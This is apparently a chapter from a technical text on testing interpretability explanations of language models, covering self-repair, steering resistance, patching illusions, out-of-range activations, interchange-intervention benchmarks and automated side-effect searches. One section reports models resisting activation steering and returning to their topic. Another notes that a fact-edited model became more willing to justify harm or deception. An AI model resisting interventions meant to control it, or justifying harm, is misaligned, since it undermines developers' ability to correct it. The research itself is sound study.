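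An editor can check whether information is present by testing the probe on cases where that information is no longer correlated with anything else. For triage, the physician-written cases alone would provide such a test, since they include 68 benign ones. If the probe fails on them, the claim that the network represents hazards is no longer supported. If it succeeds, the editor can remove that information from the activations and see whether the network's answers change, a method called amnesic probing. Unchanged answers suggest that the network holds the information but does not use it for this task.

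### Self-repair

Removing a component the network does use can also leave the answer almost unchanged, because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to teach a network to cope with missing parts.

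*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single attention heads. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on another text and recorded how the score of the correct next token changed. The part that other components made up is

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 2 to the score, replacing its output in a way that removes that whole contribution should lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.8, the self-repair is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Across a million tokens of text, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, but it was imperfect.

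Compensation can occur without a backup component. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John from the previous section, which should end with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two later heads, called negative heads, lower the score of a word that has appeared in the text if earlier layers already favour it. When researchers disable the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" by less.

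The paper calculates how much of the repair each later component c explains:

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over all later components i of (y_i − x_i)

Here x is a component's contribution to the model's preference for "Mary" before the intervention, and y is its contribution afterwards. A negative head whose contribution goes from −1.5 to −0.5 therefore adds 1 to the repair. Together, the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair.

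When self-repair occurs, the disabled head's direct contribution disappears, as the explanation predicts, but the contributions of later components shift in the opposite direction. Holding those components at their original activations should then produce the predicted drop in the score. If the head never contributed, holding them fixed will make no difference. This test measures only the head's direct effect on the output, because it also blocks any influence that passes through later components.

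Self-repair is a poor explanation for the SAE result in the triage study. It was only partial in these experiments, but to explain the result it would have had to keep every hazard in its original category in all three conditions.

### Models that return to the topic

A steered model can also return to its original topic partway through an answer while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

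In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included a stray mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of steered trials, and in 3.8 per cent of all trials the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, all smaller, improved in this way in less than 1 per cent of trials. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures include only restarts that the model stated explicitly, so they exclude any unannounced return to the topic.

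Off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart under steering need not mean that the model detects interference with its activations. In a prefilling control, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that had gone off topic and gave them to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its own answer. This copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. Its restarts improved the answer about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. Steering therefore makes restarts both rarer and less successful.

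The control does not explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering is still active. It may do so because each on-topic sentence makes the next one more likely to be on topic. To test this, the researchers went back to 447 successful recoveries and scored the steered text under three conditions.

| Text before the scored part | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
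| The model's own off-topic start and correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounted for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from internal processes it triggers. Selection is another possible source. They chose the 447 answers because the model had recovered in them, which raises the score in the last row but not in the other two.

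Some evidence suggests that particular features contribute to restarts. The researchers found 26 features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting these to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while switching off randomly chosen features with similar activity did not reduce the rate of successful recoveries. About half of the 26 were more active on matching answers and half on mismatched ones, so the researchers don't describe them as a monitoring circuit.

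Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic had a much larger effect, raising the restart rate to 31.7 per cent. A developer who combines steering with such a prompt might therefore weaken the steering without meaning to.

Scoring an answer in sections can distinguish this kind of resistance from a wrong label. If the label is right but the model resists the change, the early part of the answer will match the label and later parts will not. A feature with the wrong label, or one whose label describes its inputs but not its effects, should produce no related text in any section. In the triage study, the program looked for warning phrases anywhere in the advice, so a warning that the model later withdrew would still have counted as a caught hazard.

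### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

Successful interventions can also mislead. If an intervention changes the answer through a route that the network does not normally use, it can point an editor to a component that has no role in the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from one run to another. For a single direction v of length 1, the formula is

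new activation = h + ((h′ − h) · v) × v

where h is the activation in the current run and h′ the activation in the other run.

Their example is a network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first activation is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 in normal use but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

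Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, using the activation from a run with x = 5.

1. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if someone had patched the third activation, although the patch did not touch it. The first activation supplied the difference between the runs, and the dormant second one turned that difference into a change in the output. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the first two activations carry the input.

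Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for where the network stores which name comes first. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average.

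| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the layer 8 feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
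| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing the feed-forward block's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, although an editor might expect from the first row that the block matters. Removing the disconnected part of the direction took away most of the effect. In the residual stream, neither change made much difference, so Makelov and colleagues consider the direction there faithful to the network's own calculation. They still found an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing its weights with random numbers. They also connect this mechanism to rank-one fact edits, which could work in a similar way in layers that don't hold the fact.

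### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion would also label plainly correct directions as illusions. In the small network, the third activation carries the input, so patching along (0, 0, 1) should pass. But part of that direction has no effect on the output, and when they removed that part, the patch produced 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

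The reply's figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives the full 5, and the correct direction passes the test. The illusory direction then passes too, because this network has a single output and every direction that affects it leaves the same remaining direction. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions here, so the reply is right about the small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block has 768 outputs.

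Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The patch in the feed-forward block switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a task, so a patch that removes nearly half of the preference still matters. They also tested on names and sentence templates that had not appeared in training. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger for a second experiment, about facts. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and many directions could pass that test without representing anything general.

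The deeper disagreement is about cancellation. Two directions in a feed-forward block might both carry the information but cancel each other out, and patching along one of them would reveal this. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the experiment with random weights supports their view, since untrained weights cannot have learned to cancel.

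Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure the problem without settling what to call it. They compare a trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training and transfers everything the network computed there. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. For one pair of runs, the largest effect that a single direction can have is

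½ × (w · Δ + ‖w‖ × ‖Δ‖)

where Δ is the difference between the activations and w measures how strongly the output responds to each of them. In the small network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1), so the whole patch adds 4 but the best direction adds about 8.3. It would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the other input produces only 5. Training that rewards larger effects tends to find such directions.

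Tanyel and Ayvaz identified 4,630 places in six small language models where patching the whole activation had no clear positive effect. A direction trained with DAS's usual objective still shifted the output at 4,300 of them, mostly by small amounts. An effect from the trained direction alone shows that an edit there can influence the network, but it isn't evidence that the network normally uses that place. If patching the whole activation also has an effect, the place matters, and an edit that failed there may have used the wrong direction.

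However, a direction can be wrong even when its effect is the same size as that of the whole patch. In the small network, the illusory direction and the whole patch both add exactly 4.

### Activations outside the normal range

The patched activation (3, 2, 1) could never occur in normal use, where the first and third numbers are equal and the second is 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions create activations outside the network's normal range. The paper calls this divergence harmless if later layers don't use it and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally hidden. In (3, 2, 1), the 3 is harmless because no later layer uses it, while the 2 is pernicious.

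Leaving the normal range can also make a correct explanation appear wrong. Suppose a network computes

output = x − 3 × max(0, x − 5)

and x is always between 0 and 4 in normal use. On those inputs, raising x by 1 raises the output by 1, and an explanation that says so is correct. Someone who sets x to 8 to get a large output will get −1 instead.

Weaker edits can show whether a predicted change failed to appear because the edit was too strong. A small edit, such as raising x from 3 to 4, would then have the predicted effect, whereas a wrong explanation would fail at ordinary strengths too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes detect moral concepts almost perfectly, but the largest steering effects came at strengths outside the normal range, and the researchers did not compare them with the effects of steering in random directions. Its evidence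 that the models use these concepts is therefore weaker than its evidence that probes can read them.

Keeping the edit small doesn't guarantee a normal activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs, yet it can still activate a hidden pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), methods for detecting pernicious divergence can't be validated on real networks because nobody knows which interventions on them succeed for the right reason. Researchers can train interventions to stay closer to normal activations, as the 2025 paper on divergence does, but they have tried this only in simple settings, and it also reduces harmless divergence.

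In the triage study, setting a concept in Steerling-8B to 1 raised it to 1.6 times the highest value that any concept reached across the 400 cases. Basu and colleagues therefore also tried setting each concept within the normal range, near the top of the values seen in caught hazards. This fixed 19 of 85 missed hazards and lost 24 of 47 caught ones, much the same as before, so extreme values were not the main problem. The edited concepts barely distinguished caught hazards from missed ones, with average activations of 0.053 and 0.051, so the most likely reason for the failure here is that the explanation was wrong.

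## Testing whether an edit does what the explanation predicts

The triage results were interpretable only because the researchers also edited random concepts and counted the hazards lost with each edit. A test planned in advance can include both checks for any edit, and can also show whether the edit did what the explanation predicted or merely had some other useful effect.

### Predicting the change before making it

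A full test has five steps.

1. Write down which outputs should change, in which direction and by how much, on which inputs, and what should stay the same.
2. Apply the edit to the target network itself, since a surrogate or replacement model can only confirm its own explanation.
3. Measure the intended change, any change in other behaviour, and the fluency of the output.
4. Make comparison edits of the same size that ignore the explanation, and measure the same things.
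5. Repeat the test on inputs unlike those used to find the explanation.

Madsen and colleagues express the comparison between prediction and result as a formula:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The change is in an output token's score, and ξ is a tolerance. The prediction has to come from the explanation alone, before anyone runs the edited network. Suppose an explanation predicts that removing a concept will lower the score of "goal" by 2, and ξ is 0.5. A fall of 1.7 agrees with the prediction, but falls of 0.3 and 4 do not. A test that checked only the direction of the change would accept all three.

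Lee and colleagues argue that people can't rely on an explanation for debugging unless a test could prove it wrong, which requires clear criteria for success and failure. Without a written prediction, almost any improvement can be mistaken for the intended one. In the triage study, for example, this could happen with the hazards fixed by switching hazard concepts off.

### Subtracting the effect of a random edit

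In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 wrong. Someone edits it according to an explanation of its mistakes, then makes a random edit of equal size to an unedited copy.

| Edit | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 |
| Random, same size | 25 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 7 |

The net gain due to the explanation is 3, not 30. Any disturbance will change some of the model's low-confidence answers, and some of those changes will be improvements. Even the gain of 3 could be chance, since its standard error is about 8 if the four counts vary independently. The test therefore needs more questions and many random edits.

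The comparison also depends on how many questions the model gets right before it is edited. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 right, and the edits fix and break answers at the same rates as before. The edit based on the explanation then fixes 30 answers and breaks 180, while the random edit fixes 25 and breaks 162. Both make the model worse, the first by 150 answers and the second by 137. At these rates, the edit based on the explanation does better than the random one only if the unedited model gets more than about 29 per cent of questions wrong.

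The comparison edit also has to be fair. When the edit adds a fixed vector, a random vector of the same length is a suitable comparison. If the edit was trained, the comparison edit needs the same amount of training at a random location, because trained edits at random attention heads can work just as well.

### Interchange interventions

An explanation is often a claim that a network computes an intermediate value and uses it in a particular way. To test this, researchers write the explanation as a causal model, a small program whose variables are the supposed intermediate values. They match each variable to part of the network's activations, then change the variable and the matching activations and compare the results.

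*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses column addition as an example. The causal model adds the last digits, stores a 1 if there is a carry, and adds that 1 to the tens. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47.

1. The causal model processes the source. The last digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. It processes the base with the carry fixed at 0 instead of 1, and returns 32 instead of 42.
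3. The network processes the source, and a program records the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry.
4. The network processes the base while the program replaces that part with the recorded value.
5. If the network also answers 32, it agrees with the causal model on this pair.

This swap is an interchange intervention. The score is

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs with the same output after the swap / all pairs

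In this example, the explanation predicts a specific wrong answer, which a generally disruptive edit is unlikely to produce by accident.

Well-chosen pairs can also separate rival explanations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, where the second option, C, is correct. The source question has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth, D, is correct. After the swap, the network should answer A if the swapped part holds the position of the correct option, or D if it holds the letter.

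The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best layer. DAS trains its subspace on the causal model's predictions. Muratore and Mathis's method, PSI, needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce.

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | SAE features | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | Gemma-2-2B | 28 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
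| Answer position, simple questions | Gemma-2-2B | 33 | 65 | 93 | 92 |
| Answer position, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 67 | 84 | 92 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 44 | 35 | 46 |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 55 | 65 | 64 |

DAS and PSI performed equally well when Muratore and Mathis gave them the same data and training, so the differences between them mean little. SAE features did much worse at isolating the answer's position, even though training had selected the most suitable ones.

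In the addition task, about a quarter of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit with no effect would score about 25 per cent. Gemma's score of 46 per cent is therefore weak evidence for a carry variable. *MIB* suggests that the models may not have one, or that it may not lie in a linear subspace, and a low score doesn't show which is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 suggests that models can add in other ways.

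Some tests are so easy that they barely distinguish between networks. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports one such test, which swapped the outputs of GPT-2's name movers. Accuracy was between 0.985 and 0.995 for the original model and two modified versions.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far a swap moved the output once the expected answer is the most likely one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a trained direction at the word "cherished" in a film review. It moved the output 86 per cent as far as replacing the whole input did, while copying the whole activation at the same place moved it only 10 per cent as far. They recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects, here 8.5, with any trained intervention. On CausalGym, an earlier benchmark, the published scores for DAS were typically two to three times those for copying the whole activation, so the high DAS scores there are not evidence that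 it found the variables more accurately.

An editor usually wants to set a variable to a chosen value rather than copy one from another input. Muratore and Mathis trained a controller to do this, together with the subspace it edits. With this controller, Gemma gave the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of new multiple-choice cases, but in only 63.7 per cent of addition cases, where chance was 50 per cent. On the multiple-choice task, the same controller reached 81.7 per cent in a DAS subspace and 83.9 per cent in the directions along which activations varied most. Those high-variance directions were chosen without regard to the variable, so successfully setting a value is weak evidence that an editor has found where the network stores it.

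### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, use interchange interventions to measure side effects as well as the intended change. They test whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one attribute of a city, person or object. The scores are

cause = share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to the source's

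isolation = average, over the other attributes, of the share of prompts whose answer stays the same

overall score = (cause + isolation) / 2

If a subspace holds a city's continent, copying its value from a text about Tokyo should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same swap, the completion of "People in Paris speak" should still be "French".

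An edit that does nothing gets a perfect isolation score and a cause score near zero, so its overall score is about 50 per cent. That is the baseline for judging Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B.

| What the swap copies | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

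By this measure, SAE features did slightly worse than leaving the network unchanged. Huang and colleagues selected the features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, which may be part of the problem, because what activates a feature can differ from what it does. In *MIB*'s version of the test, DAS reached 85 per cent for a city's continent in Gemma, but 67 per cent for its country and 70 per cent for its language. PSI did worse than DAS on this task for every model and attribute tested.

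Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with every supervised method they tried. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the same scores to SAE features, gives an example of a clean edit, in which the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. Anyone who claims to have isolated the country should be able to make an edit like this. But if the goal is to correct a fact, related answers may need to change too, and the unchanged language would then count as a failure. The written prediction therefore has to specify which other answers should change.

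### Inputs unlike the original ones

An edit may work only because of something the original test inputs share. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with capital letters as labels, then relabelled the options. With lower-case letters, the swap always worked. It worked on 92 to 96 per cent of pairs when only the source question had digits. When the edited question had digits, it worked on only 45 to 49 per cent, although the model answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly without an edit. The subspace evidently carries the position in both formats, but with digits the network doesn't rely on it alone.

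*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports better transfer when activations were swapped between groups of inputs that differed in frequency. In models with at least 160 million weights, the output followed the input that supplied the activation in at least 94 per cent of cases. These swaps replaced the whole activation where the model makes its prediction, which is an easier test than moving one labelled part.

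Lee and colleagues also want explanations to predict failures before anyone observes them. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition to do this for mathematical reasoning. Entrants get a difficult problem that a model has solved, and must use the model's behaviour and internals to predict whether it will still answer correctly when the problem is changed, for instance by using different numbers.

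The organisers tried two simple methods on one model. A classifier trained on the model's activations was right up to 58 per cent of the time, and one based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right up to 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results are early and come from a small sample, with margins of error of about 8 and 10 points. The confidence-based method, though more accurate, does not explain how the model solves the problem.

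### Higher accuracy in the wrong language

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a single measure can mislead. Zhao and colleagues had treated language-specific variation in a model's middle layers as interference with its reasoning. They suppressed it there and strengthened it in the last layers. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues tested 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They found the language directions by comparing activations on translations of other problems. The table shows the unedited model, the most accurate version of the edit, and the version that produced the most right answers in the question's language.

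| Edit | Right answer | Question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit to ten directions raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. But the model often switched to another language, so the share of answers that were both correct and in the question's language fell by almost 9 points.

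Punglia and colleagues then produced similar gains without editing any activations, by translating the worked examples and answer cue in the prompt while leaving each problem in its original language. Averaged over questions in languages other than English and Chinese, accuracy rose by 1.78 points with English examples, and the share of answers in the question's language fell by 64.71 points. With Chinese examples, accuracy rose by 3.42 points and that share fell by 95.45 points. Changing the language is therefore enough to produce a gain of this size, but the result doesn't prove that a language change caused the edit's gain.

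The length limit may also have contributed. The researchers stopped each answer at 512 tokens, which cut off 78.8 per cent of the unedited model's answers in Telugu. An answer in English usually needs fewer tokens, so switching to English could help the model finish within the limit.

The edit didn't remove the language information either. In a separate test, the researchers removed the directions from activations at one layer at a time and trained a new classifier on what remained. The classifier still identified the language more than 99.7 per cent of the time. The edit to one direction raised the combined score by 1.60 points, but the researchers chose it from 37 versions using the same questions, so the gain needs confirmation on new ones.

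### Searching for side effects automatically

Punglia and colleagues knew to check the language of the answers, but many side effects are harder to anticipate. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a way to search for them.

1. A program groups prompts by topic and collects answers to the same prompts from the original and the edited model.
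2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Another language model reads new answers without knowing which model wrote them, and uses the hypothesis to score which model each one fits better.
4. A statistical test keeps the hypotheses whose scores separate the two models, with a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

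Pope and colleagues checked that the search works by prompting a model to adopt 36 different personas, with four runs for each. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that matched the persona, even though the search used only prompts on other topics. On average, 65 per cent of the topics led to a match.

They then used ROME to make ten edits to Llama 3 8B. A conventional test with yes-or-no questions showed almost no change in the model's expressed values and personality, but on one set of prompts, an average of 37 of 50 hypotheses from the search passed the statistical test. The edited model drifted into unrelated text about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and often described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new facts had probably carried over into other answers. The model was also more willing to justify harm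 or deception.

These differences were moderate. Given one answer from each model, the scores would rank the two correctly roughly 63 to 71 per cent of the time. A hypothesis also often combines several differences, which the test scores together, so it can pass even if only part of it is right.

The search can miss side effects that its prompts don't bring out. Pope and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed, but an average of 10 out of 50 passed on prompts that ask the model to complete factual text. The altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong.

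The search also examines typical answers, so it may miss failures that are rare or that appear only when someone deliberately provokes them. It compares the edited model only with the original, so it can't show whether a random weight change of the same size would have had similar side effects. Running the same search on randomly edited copies would test this, at about nine cents per hypothesis.
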